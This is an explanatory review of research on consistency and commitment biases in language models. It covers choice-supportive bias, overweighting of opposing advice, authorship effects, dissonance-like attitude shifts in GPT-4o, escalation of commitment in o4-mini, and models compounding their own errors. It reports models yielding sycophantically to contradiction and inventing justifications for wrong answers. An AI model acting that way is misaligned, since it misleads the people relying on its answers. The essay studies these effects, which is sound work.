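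No study of people can include the hidden condition, because someone who has just picked an answer and rated their confidence in it remembers both even when the answer sheet is covered. A language model carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless someone writes it into the text. The researchers knew Gemma's earlier answer and confidence, but the text they gave it contained neither.

On average, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call this drop a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on human decisions. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% when the answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. With neutral advice, Gemma never changed its answer when it was visible. The averages imply that it changed in about 12% of neutral cases when the answer was hidden, because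 its choice of letter is partly random.

Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on average, which is harder to justify than the steadier choices. Suppose Gemma gives option b a probability of 0.70 and then picks b. The letter came from Gemma's own probabilities, so it adds no information about the city, and the confidence should stay at 0.70. An increase of 0.21 would take it to 0.91. This is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world. With neutral advice and the answer hidden, Gemma's confidence differed from the ideal by only 0.001 on average, so the "xx" had little effect. With the answer visible, its confidence was 0.210 too high.

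### How far opposing advice should move a model

To judge the response to advice, the researchers compared Gemma with an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule. Let p be the confidence in the first answer and a the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, the confidence should become

(1 − a)p / [(1 − a)p + a(1 − p)].

If a model is 80% confident in b and an adviser with 70% accuracy says the answer is a, the formula lowers the model's confidence in b to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63. That is a fall of 0.17, and b remains the more likely answer. With the first answer hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the formula allows. A shift that large would lower confidence in this example by 0.43, to 0.37, and the model would switch to a. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.095 times as far as the formula allows.

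The formula also implies that an ideal observer switches only when p is smaller than a. Gemma switched far more readily. In a larger run with 10,000 questions per condition and the first answer hidden, it followed opposing advice more often than not whenever its confidence was below 0.77 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.92 for one with 60% and 0.96 for one with 70%, instead of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. The questions had two choices, so 50% accuracy was no better than chance, and Gemma's prompt included this fact.

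Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma is especially sensitive to contradiction, because it overweighted opposing advice and hardly overweighted support. The contrast between 2.58 and 1.095 probably exaggerates this sensitivity, because confidence can't exceed 1. In the example above, support from the same adviser should raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.90, which leaves little room to overshoot. A model that treated this adviser as 90% accurate, whether the adviser agreed or disagreed, would shift its confidence 2.9 times as far as it should after opposition and 1.7 times as far after support. General overtrust in the adviser could therefore produce much of the asymmetry, though overtrust of this size would give a higher figure for support than Gemma's 1.095.

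The placement of the advice may matter too. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open model, short notes naming a wrong option on questions it otherwise almost never missed. When the note gave no argument, the model's error rate was 10.9% with the note at the end of the system prompt and 21.7% with the note after the answer options, just before the model's reply. Kumaran and colleagues always put the advice in the last message before the final answer, where a bare claim would have its strongest effect. In their hidden condition, the adviser's letter was also the only answer in the conversation.

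Three other models also changed their first answer less often when it was shown to them. Two of them, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, also gave too much weight to opposing advice. The researchers could not check this for the third, o1-preview, because OpenAI's interface does not give access to its probabilities.

| Model | Drop in changes of mind when the answer is visible, all advice | Changes under opposing advice, answer visible | Changes under opposing advice, answer hidden | Confidence change relative to Bayes' rule, opposing advice, answer hidden |
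|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 39.2% | 85.0% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 39.2% | 73.8% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 83.8% | 87.9% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 36.2% | 81.8% | not measurable |

When the advice was neutral, GPT-4o changed its answer in 0.7% of cases if the answer was visible and in 35.2% if it was hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, showing the answer hardly reduced changes. Some of the gap under neutral advice may come from hiding the answer, since GPT-4o's confidence was then 0.154 below the ideal, as if the "xx" shown in place of the answer had been treated as a sign that it was wrong. For o1-preview, which reasons before it replies, keeping the first answer may be partly rational. The second conversation included that answer but not the reasoning behind it, so the answer could carry information that the model no longer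 had. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, could not use the advice sensibly and changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%).

### Copying, and a change of author

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma sticks to a visible answer merely by copying the letter. They used a task that Gemma could do perfectly, picking the even number out of two, and put the wrong answer in its turn. Averaged over the kinds of advice, Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its own, correct answer in 8.8%, so it clearly did read the question again.

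The test therefore rules out blind copying, but not a weaker tendency to repeat. Suppose a visible letter adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing it. A model with no idea of the answer would then repeat the letter 88% of the time, while one that is 99.9% sure of the other option would repeat it in fewer than 1% of cases. Such a tendency could therefore affect answers about city latitudes much more than answers about even numbers. Gemma did keep a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

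Models may also rely more on what is written in the conversation than on what they have to recall from training. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt and repeated the experiment. Gemma changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden, even though the facts were now in the prompt too. The preprint is inconsistent about whether this gap is significantly smaller than the original one, but most of the effect remained either way.

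In the most informative control, the user's message said that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This difference is not statistically significant, so the bias had disappeared or nearly disappeared. The control is also better evidence against copying than the even-number task, because the published wording changes the user's second message and apparently leaves the letter in the model's own turn. If so, a circuit that repeats letters had the same letter to repeat in the same place, but attributing the answer to another model still removed the effect.

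An ideal observer would have done the reverse, because Gemma learns nothing new from its own answer, whereas the opinion of a second model of similar size is evidence unless the two models make all the same mistakes.

Besides attributing the answer to another model, the new prompt described that model's accuracy as "unknown", just before giving a percentage for the adviser. The original prompt did not describe Gemma's own accuracy this way. Gemma might have ignored the relabelled answer because the prompt gave no reason to trust it, rather than because it came from another model. A run in which the prompt calls both accuracies unknown, or gives both the same figure, would remove this doubt.

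### Later experiments on authorship

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) found the same preference for a model's own position without any remark about accuracy. They asked eight tuned models to respond to 78 moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7 and recorded each model's usual answer. They then presented a different position as the previous answer of the model, the user or another AI. A model counted as committed if it now gave that position a higher probability than its usual answer. GPT-4o committed in 91% of cases when the position was attributed to itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 were 80%, 61% and 49%.

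The effect depends on a few words. Wang and Koch removed "Note that" and "your", separately and together, from the phrase "Note that your previous answer was". GPT-4o committed in 80.6% of cases with both, 24.2% with only "your", 13.3% with only "Note that" and 10.8% with neither. Across the four models in this test, "your" made a significant difference and "Note that" alone did not.

Sycophancy does not easily explain GPT-4o's results, since agreeing with the user's own view would please the user more directly than agreeing with the model's supposed earlier one. But moral dilemmas have no correct answer, so a model told that it previously chose 6 might reasonably treat this as information about its own view. The latitude questions are a cleaner test of bias because they do have correct answers.

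The effect is much weaker in newer models. The five that Wang and Koch class as newer, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted a supposed earlier answer in only 12% to 42% of cases. All five still favoured an answer presented as their own over one attributed to another AI, by 5 points in GPT-5.4 and up to 27 in Qwen-3.7-Max. Wang and Koch connect the decline to efforts to make models less sycophantic. If they are right, post-training can weaken the effect of presenting an answer as the model's own, but the newer models also differ in size, data and much else.

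Wang and Koch then argued against the planted position, restating it under the same label. GPT-4o still preferred it in 26% of the cases where it had committed to it, and the other models did so in 27% to 86%. The label no longer mattered for GPT-4o, whose rate was within a point of 24% for each of the three labelled authors. This seems to count against the persona explanation, since a character that keeps its word should defend its own position more stubbornly than someone else's, but the comparison is not quite fair. GPT-4o accepted another AI's position in only 17% of cases, probably those where it found the position attractive anyway, and such positions should be easier to defend.

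Ni's results conflict more directly with those of Kumaran and colleagues. Qwen3.5-27B first answered multiple-choice questions with a few sentences of reasoning. Ni then replayed the whole answer, either as the model's own previous turn or as "another participant's worked solution", and added a note in favour of a wrong option. On 100 questions that the model got right only some of the time, the note turned 27.6% of its correct answers wrong when no earlier answer was in view. Replaying the answer as the model's own reduced this effect by 22.3 percentage points, and attributing it to another participant reduced it by 22.2. When the note included a persuasive false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. Ni does not rule out a five-point difference between own and quoted answers, but found no sign of a contrast like the one in Gemma.

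Replaying the model's answer also made its mistakes harder to correct. When the model's first answer was wrong, a note that only named the right option corrected 80.2% of cases when no earlier answer was shown and 23.3% when the model's own worked answer was replayed. After allowing for corrections that happen without any note, the replay reduced the note's effect by 40 points. The pressure to stay consistent is strong here, but it seems to depend on the text and hardly at all on the supposed author.

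Reasons may matter more than authorship when both are present, which would reconcile these results. A worked solution supports its conclusion regardless of who wrote it, but Kumaran and colleagues showed Gemma only an answer letter, with no support beyond who had written it. Ni's closest test to their relabelled condition used a bare conclusion attributed to another participant, but about a fifth of those outputs hit the length limit and the result was inconclusive. The models are also a generation apart, and Wang and Koch's data suggest that authorship now matters less.

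Labels still matter when several models debate a question. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that models uncritically adopt their peers' answers far more often than they cling to their own. Removing the names, so that a model could not tell its own answer from a peer's, reduced the bias.

These results may not apply to ordinary conversations, where only the turn markers show who wrote what. Kumaran and colleagues, like Wang and Koch, explicitly told the model that an answer was its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked models whether they, the user or the system had written the preceding message, and counted only seven of 25 as recognising their own messages. A model that fails this test could still respond to the markers in some other way, but authorship may not affect its response much unless the prompt uses the word "your".

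### Persona, imitation or reward

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the choice-supportive bias to "a drive for self-consistency" and compare it to similar findings in people. They also suggest that a visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. A drive for consistency would suit a persona that keeps its word, or a model rewarded in training for steadiness, while a pure text predictor treats the answer as evidence. The preprint does not separate these two explanations.

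The authorship effect alone can't distinguish between the explanations either, since imitation also predicts one. But under imitation, another speaker's answer should still have some influence, as in the earlier example with two speakers, where it raised the predicted probability of agreement from 0.5 to 0.662. Gemma showed no such influence. On its face, this favours the persona explanation or a reward for steadiness, both of which predict that someone else's answer has little or no effect. The remark about unknown accuracy weakens this inference considerably, since a good imitator of human text would also discount a source described that way. Ni's results point towards imitation, or at least towards something that responds to content regardless of authorship.

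Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models yield too much because training on human preferences may make them too deferential. The yielding fits a reward for agreeableness, but the user only reported a contradiction from a fictitious third party, so the reward would have to produce a habit of deferring to almost anyone. They also argue that sycophancy cannot fully explain the results. Sycophancy should make a model overweight agreement as well as disagreement, Gemma yielded less when it was more confident, and a purely sycophantic model would not resist advice more when it can see its own answer. The third argument is the strongest, because the limited room for confidence to rise explains part of the asymmetry between agreement and disagreement, and a sycophantic model could still yield more easily when it is unsure.

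Comparing models with people gives a rough test of whether imitation explains how models respond to advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports from earlier research that people revise their estimates after advice but stay too close to their first ones. Gemma 3 12B behaved similarly when it could see its own answer, because seeing the answer raised its confidence more than overreacting to the advice lowered it. Its confidence after opposing advice was 0.086 above the ideal. GPT-4o's was 0.250 below the ideal, which is the opposite of the human pattern and harder to attribute to imitation. However, written conversations may differ from laboratory behaviour. If people mention contrary opinions mostly when those opinions turn out to be right, a model trained to predict text would learn to give way to them.

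The later studies don't show how much of the effect comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to state their confidence in an answer and later let them either commit to it or say "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model's readiness to stand by an answer is thus partly separate from its estimate of whether the answer is true, and a persona or a reward for steadiness could change that readiness without changing the estimate. But all the models in that study had been through post-training, as had those tested by Wang and Koch and by Ni.

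The nearest evidence on pretrained models is from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which found that every pretrained model it tested changed its probabilities by less than Bayes' rule requires when it received new evidence. Gemma and GPT-4o changed theirs by too much, so post-training may have turned underreaction into overreaction. The comparison is loose, because the pretrained models received evidence about a proposition, with no adviser and no first answer of their own. Ni also cites work by Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) on the attention heads through which several kinds of cue influence an answer. Its title describes a pretrained mechanism that post-training tunes, and Ni reports that reinforcement learning strengthens the heads. If the same holds for advice from another model, pretraining would make models sensitive to that advice and post-training would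 make them too sensitive. Kumaran and colleagues propose running their experiment on models without preference training.

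## Human commitment experiments repeated on language models

Researchers have also repeated social psychology experiments on language models and found some of the human effects but not others. GPT-4o rated Vladimir Putin more favourably after writing a positive essay about him, and the shift was about a third larger when the prompt offered a choice of sides. OpenAI's o4-mini moved money out of a failing division that it had chosen itself, but put most of the money into a failing division when it played an executive who had championed that division for decades. Imitation of human text and a learned persona would each be expected to produce some human patterns in a model. The experiments are weak evidence about post-training, because none of them compares a base model with its tuned version.

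### Dissonance and self-perception in people

In 1959, the psychologists Leon Festinger and J. Merrill Carlsmith gave people the long, dull task of turning pegs on a board. They then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the task was enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did.

Later experiments often replaced the lie with an essay. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, give the example of someone who opposes single-payer healthcare, in which the state pays for treatment, but agrees to write an argument for it as a favour. People who do this often come to like the policy more. If their employer orders them to write the same argument, their view changes little or not at all.

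Festinger attributed these shifts to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. They cannot undo the action, so they change their attitude. Mahzarin Banaji, who worked on the essay experiments with Lehr, gives a similar example in Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025). A smoker who hears about the dangers may question the evidence or think of a chain-smoking grandmother who has reached 90. An order or a large payment reduces the discomfort because it gives people a reason for what they did.

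Daryl Bem's self-perception theory proposes that people work out their own attitudes much as an observer would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. They don't have to feel any discomfort. Someone who praises a task for $1 concludes that they must have liked it, while someone who does so for $20 can attribute the praise to the money. According to *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, psychologists came to accept both theories, applying self-perception when people's attitudes are vague to begin with and dissonance when an action clearly contradicts a belief.

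Dissonance theory and self-perception theory often predict the same behaviour, but dissonance would require something in a language model that works like discomfort, while self-perception requires only an inference from behaviour to attitude. A text predictor makes that inference about any writer, as in the earlier example with two kinds of author.

### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr and colleagues collected essays of about 600 words from GPT-4o through the ChatGPT website in October 2024. In their first study, GPT-4o wrote an essay in favour of Putin in 50 conversations, an essay against him in another 50, and an essay about the normal distribution in 50 control conversations. To get a favourable essay, they told GPT-4o that it could freely choose which side to argue, but that they already had some anti-Putin essays and needed more pro-Putin ones. To get a hostile essay, they said they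 already had some pro-Putin essays and needed more anti-Putin ones.

They then announced an unrelated task and told GPT-4o to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge. GPT-4o rated Putin on four seven-point scales, covering his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policy and his vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not influence another. GPT-4o's verbal and numerical ratings sometimes differed, so the researchers combined them. For example, it might call Putin a "slightly to somewhat bad" leader, which is 2.5 on the scale, but give him 3.5.

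On average, GPT-4o rated Putin 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favourable essay, 1.03 below it after a hostile one, and almost exactly at the mean after the control essay. The ratings shifted despite an instruction to ignore the essay.

Lehr and colleagues stress that the effect is much larger than in people. The two Putin conditions differ by a Cohen's d of 3.8, which is the difference between their average scores divided by the spread of scores within each group. But 50 runs of one model probably vary less than 50 people do, so a modest difference on the seven-point scale could produce a very large d.

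Their second study, with 900 conversations, tested free choice. Half the prompts kept the offer of a choice, and the other half told GPT-4o that it "must" write a particular kind of essay and ended by insisting on it. Compared with the matching control group, favourable essays raised the ratings by 0.95 standard deviations when ordered and 1.24 when chosen. Hostile essays lowered them by 0.81 when ordered and 1.09 when chosen. Choice therefore made both shifts about a third larger. Ordered essays still had roughly three quarters of the effect of chosen ones, which Lehr and colleagues acknowledge is unlike the usual human result.

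To check whether GPT-4o had simply written more persuasive essays when it had a choice, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the quality of all 600 Putin essays and how positively they portrayed him. Controlling for these ratings hardly changed the effect of choice. Inserting the same essay after both prompts would be a stricter control, because it would also remove any differences Claude missed.

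### Whether free choice rules out plain prediction

Lehr and colleagues consider a simpler explanation, which they call a context window effect, in which a favourable essay earlier in the conversation makes further favourable text more likely. They accept that this could explain the first study and part of the second, but argue that the effect would be the same whether or not GPT-4o had a choice. Because choice did have an effect, they conclude that GPT-4o has developed a functional counterpart of the human self. They do not claim that it is conscious, and think it most likely mimics human characteristics picked up from language.

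Their argument works against a model in which only the tone of the essay carries over. It fails against one that infers who is writing. Suppose half of all possible writers admire Putin. When researchers offer a choice but say they need favourable essays, 90% of admirers and 40% of critics write one. When researchers order a favourable essay, 95% of admirers and 90% of critics comply. The probability that the writer of a favourable essay is an admirer is then

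0.90 / (0.90 + 0.40) = 0.69 after a choice,

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 0.51 after an order.

The percentages are invented, but any predictor that has learned how people behave under orders should treat an ordered essay as weaker evidence of the writer's opinion. Imitation therefore predicts an effect of choice, just as Bem's theory does for people. The small size of that effect in GPT-4o still needs explaining. The order removed about a quarter of GPT-4o's shift, compared with almost all of the shift in the example. Some of the remaining shift is probably the carryover of tone and content that Lehr and colleagues describe.

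A persona that keeps its word could also produce the choice effect, since people feel more bound by what they chose to say. Training for agreeableness explains the effect poorly. A user who insists on a favourable essay seems to want it more than a user who just has too few favourable essays, so an agreeable model should have shifted more when ordered to write one. Agreeableness might still contribute to the shift seen in both conditions, although the instruction to ignore the essay was meant to guard against that.

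The prompts also differ in more than whether they offer a choice. The ordering prompts never ask for an essay on the other side, and the odd phrase "I insist" may itself affect the later ratings. Lehr and colleagues used only one wording of each kind. Armstrong's result in Qwen3-4B reversed after the system prompt changed, which is a reason not to rely on a single wording. The difference would be much more convincing if it persisted across several ways of offering a choice and of giving an order.

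### When the user supplies the essay

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first Putin study on the chat website, then through OpenAI's API, and finally with a single block of text labelled as either the user's or the model's. In each version, either the model wrote the essay or the user's message contained it. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay every time, even when the user had supplied all the text. Cummins and colleagues conclude that the effect does not require dissonance or a sense of self.

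This is good evidence that the essay's content causes at least some of the shift. If the user wrote the essay, GPT-4o has no earlier act of its own to justify and no commitment to keep. The result also fits Ni's finding that the supposed author of a worked solution hardly mattered. Agreeableness could explain the shift here too, because a user who provides a favourable essay may seem to agree with it. Authorship may still affect the size of the shift, even though the shift appeared in every condition.

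Cummins and colleagues also object that the context window is not a rival explanation, since every effect in a language model depends on the text in its context. That is true, but it doesn't count against the persona explanation, because the model would infer a persona from the same text. More importantly, they repeated only the first study, so they did not test the effect of free choice.

In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and offered new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. The title of their original study's preprint referred to "cognitive consistency", which they changed to "cognitive dissonance" for publication in PNAS. Their experiments cannot support the narrower term, because self-perception theory also predicts the shifts and the effect of choice.

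### Simulated participants

Playing a human character does not seem to be enough to reproduce these effects. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 play participants in three classic experiments. Each participant had a name, a personality and invented memories, including one of signing up for the study.

Some participants also followed a fixed series of reasoning steps based on a psychological theory. In the Festinger version, they listed the character's attitudes and beliefs, looked for conflicts with the character's behaviour and picked a way to resolve them. Another version followed Elliot Aronson, who held that conflicts matter only when they involve a person's image of themselves as moral or competent. In the Bem version, participants considered what kind of person the character was, what kind of situation this was,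 and what such a person would do in it. A minimal version included the role and the memories but none of these steps.

One of the experiments was Jack Brehm's from 1956. Participants rate several products, choose one of two to take home and then rate them all again. People raise their rating of the chosen product, and raise it more after a hard choice between similarly rated products. Matyas and colleagues ran 50 simulations per condition, with ratings on an eight-point scale.

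| Participants | Change in rating of the chosen product, hard choice | Change, easy choice |
|---|---|---|
| People in Brehm's experiment | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Festinger version | 1.18 | 0.15 |
| Aronson version | 1.55 | 0.29 |
| Bem version | 1.45 | −0.50 |
| Minimal version | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The minimal version's change of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.14, so it may be due to chance. Matyas and colleagues report no attitude change for this version in the other two experiments, including the peg task.

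The success of the other versions is less informative because Matyas and colleagues adjusted the scenarios and reasoning steps until the human results appeared. The Festinger version's instructions even stated that people usually rationalise completed actions instead of reversing them. The Bem version is more interesting because it had no step that looked for conflict or discomfort, yet its rating rose at least as much after a hard choice. A model can apparently produce the human pattern by identifying what sort of person it is playing, although it seems to need prompting to do so.

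GPT-4o changed its ratings of Putin without such prompting. A plausible reason is that it had just written 600 words for or against him, while the minimal participants had only picked a product, which added little text in the product's favor.

### Investing more in a failing division

A second line of human research studies escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing project because of what one has already invested. Money already spent can't be recovered, so only the expected return on new money should affect the decision. In the classic experiment, participants play an executive who gives research money to one of a company's two divisions, learns how that division performed over the next five years, and then divides a further sum between the two. People are most likely to keep funding a failing division when they chose it themselves.

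Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran this task and three variants on o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. In the first sub-study, o4-mini gave $10 million to one division and later split $20 million between the two. In a comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first decision. They ran each combination of decision-maker and outcome 500 times.

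After a poor result, o4-mini gave the original division $4.65 million on average if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. After a good result, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million, respectively. The model therefore gave slightly less to a failing division when it had made the earlier choice itself, whereas people give more.

The set-up may have encouraged this. In the original experiment, people wrote their names on the case materials, which reinforced their sense of responsibility. Barkett and colleagues instead told o4-mini that its job depended on sound judgement, which is also a reason to be careful with money. They asked it to consider future earnings, and the new figures were a good reason to change course. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, the facts about the city stayed the same, so models had less reason to drop their first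 answer. Outcome-based reinforcement learning might also have made o4-mini better at ignoring past costs, but the sub-study did not include an earlier version of the model for comparison.

In the second sub-study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. Barkett and colleagues describe the results inconsistently, at one point as support for the vice-president's plan and at another as support for escalation. This doesn't affect the 500 runs in which the vice-president planned to put more money into a failing division, because supporting the plan then meant supporting escalation. In those runs, o4-mini never supported the plan. Since it had made no earlier decision, this shows only that it recognised a bad investment.

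In the third, two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about what to do after a poor result. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 115 of 249 runs (46.2%) when one copy decided and the other advised, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when the two decided as equals. They interpret this as a social effect in which peers reinforce a bad decision.

Mutual agreement could contribute to the escalation, since Choi and colleagues found that models in debates adopt their peers' answers far too easily. But agreement alone cannot explain near-universal escalation, because one of the two models must first propose favoring the failing division, and a single o4-mini gave such a division less than a quarter of the money.

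Barkett and colleagues also make errors in reporting this sub-study. They give the average share of money for one division as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, but 0.487 overall, when the overall figure should be about 0.73. They also say that chance would produce about 68 cases of escalation in each condition, but with 364 cases in total, the number should be about 182. The figure of 68 would be right for the runs without escalation, so they may have swapped the labels. Until someone checks the data, the 99.2% figure is weak evidence.

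The fourth sub-study tested strong identity pressure. The system prompt described a vice-president of finance who had championed a now-declining division for more than twenty years. This character held stock options tied to the division, feared for their job and reputation, was going through a divorce and had a child's university fees to pay. Across 2,000 runs, o4-mini gave the declining division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97% of runs.

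Barkett and colleagues tested the average against an even split, but an unbiased investor would presumably give a declining division less than half. A better comparison would use the same figures without the biography, but they did not run one. The stock options also give the character a financial motive to support the division, regardless of past decisions. The quartiles imply that at least half of the runs gave one of two exact figures, 64.61% or 83.60%, so the 2,000 runs amount to far fewer than 2,000 independent observations.

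The contrast between the first and fourth sub-studies is still evidence about what causes consistency pressure. In the first, o4-mini made the decision itself and readily abandoned it. In the fourth, it supported a decision that the prompt attributed to its character. If training had taught the model to stick to its own answers, its commitment should have been stronger in the first sub-study. The results fit better with a persona whose traits determine how firmly it stands by past decisions, because the prompt in the fourth sub-study described someone with strong reasons not to back down.

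Imitation can also explain the fourth sub-study. In stories and business cases, executives with so much at stake often stick with a decision for too long, and a good text predictor would continue the story the same way. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if the experimenter kept the motives and the earlier decision constant and varied only whether the character was stubborn or quick to admit mistakes.

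### Better descriptions of the chosen option

People also tend to remember the options they chose as better than they were. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four tuned models for this bias. In one test, a model chose among five options with ten features each and then had to match each feature to its option. GPT-4o-mini correctly matched 66% of the good features of its chosen option, but only 34% of those of the rejected options. The gap was 12 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6 to 7 for the other two models.

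In another test, each of the five options had three good, three bad and three neutral features. The model chose an option, gave its reasons and then assessed the neutral features. GPT-4o scored each assessment from −5 (clearly unfavourable to the option) to +5 (clearly favourable). The table shows the average scores from 50 trials per model. The last two columns show the gap between chosen and rejected options after two attempts to reduce it, one by asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other by fine-tuning.

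| Model | Chosen option | Rejected options | Gap | Gap with step-by-step reasoning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.76 | −2.54 | 4.30 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 2.30 | −3.00 | 5.30 | 1.43 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.23 | −0.23 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.07 | −3.30 | 5.37 | −0.01 | 0.28 |

Some of the gap may come from the model's existing preference rather than from having made a choice. The model presumably chose the option whose good and bad features it preferred, and that preference could also make it describe the option's neutral features more favourably. To measure consistency pressure alone, the experimenter would have to insert a randomly selected choice into the model's own turn and check whether the model then described that option's neutral features more favourably.

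Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to training data in which writers regularly give favourable reasons for their choices. This is a plausible version of the imitation explanation, since people explaining a purchase mention its advantages and rarely praise the product they didn't buy. However, the researchers did not examine the training data, and a persona that defends its decisions would describe the options in the same way.

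Zhuang and colleagues used only 2,500 examples for fine-tuning. Most present the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one, so that the model learns to assess it the same way in both cases. This cut the bias by an average of 94% in the assessments and 82% in the memory test. Supervised fine-tuning can thus nearly remove the effect, at least on tasks that resemble the training examples. This doesn't show where the bias came from, however, because further training can suppress a habit learned in pretraining as well as one learned in earlier post-training.

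The much smaller gap in Qwen3-235B could reflect different post-training, but its pretraining also differed from that of the other three. GPT-4o and o4-mini are tuned models too, so the essay and investment results could also come from either pretraining or post-training. Running the choice task as plain text on a base model, with a randomly inserted choice, would show whether a model favours chosen options before post-training.

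## Mistakes that models leave uncorrected in their own text

Plain mistakes are easier to study than attitudes or investments because there is a right answer, and the model can often give it. Tuned models correct many mistakes in a user's turn that they leave uncorrected in their own. Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, measured this gap in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025). He attributes it to post-training data that contain hardly any corrections. Training on a few thousand examples with corrections closes most of the gap, but so does adding the word "Wait", without any training. Tsui didn't test any models that had only been pretrained, so his results don't show whether the gap exists before post-training.

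### Answers that come before the reasoning

The 9677 example comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions that models tend to answer too early. One set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always is. Another asks whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none did. Each question in the last set lists 12 flights among 14 cities and asks whether they provide a route from one particular city to another, which they never do. To defend a wrong answer, a model has to invent a factor, a senator's degree or a flight, and the researchers can check each of these.

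ChatGPT began its reply with "Yes" or "No" in 98.40% of cases and GPT-4 in 95.67%. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that large enough problems about primes or routes need more steps than a transformer can perform for a single token. The first word was therefore often a guess, and ChatGPT answered 39.87% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 16.6%. Whenever the models were wrong, they went on to justify the wrong answer.

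The researchers then asked about each false claim in a new conversation, for example whether 10733 is divisible by 3. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. The right reply to these checks was always "No", but a tendency to say "No" can't explain the results for senators and flights, where the models' wrong first answer was "Yes". It could explain the results for prime numbers, because a model that tends to say "No" about numbers would wrongly deny that 9677 is prime and then rightly deny that 13 divides it.

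Asking the models to think step by step before answering greatly reduced their error rates, to 0% on the senator questions, at most 10% on primes and at most 30% on flights. When GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a false claim that the model could reject in 94.90% of cases when shown the claim on its own. A mistake in the middle of the reasoning could apparently lead to further mistakes, just as a wrong first word did.

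Chakrabarti measured how this happens from one claim to the next in long factual answers. His measure is a ratio:

relative risk = P(false claim | previous claim false) / P(false claim | previous claim true),

where "false" means that a search found no support for the claim. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model he compared, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 in the one with 8 billion. Part of this rise comes from the measure. The smallest model made a false claim after 74% of its true ones, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1/0.74, or 1.35. For the larger model the figure was 29%, which left far more room. The ratio of the odds has no such ceiling, and it still rises from about 1.4 to 2.4. Chakrabarti also limited one comparison to answers that mixed true and false claims, so that hard topics would not produce the whole effect. Hard facts may still occur next to each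 other within an answer, though, and would then produce runs of false claims even if no claim influenced the next.

### Errors planted in a long history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) changed the earlier statement while keeping everything else the same, which neither of these comparisons did. It used a very simple task. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total. The researchers score each addition separately, so an early slip does not make every later turn count as wrong.

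Sinha and colleagues wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, made a chosen share of them wrong and measured accuracy in turn 100. Models were less accurate in turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors, which shows that length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. They call this self-conditioning, because the model conditions on its own past mistakes.

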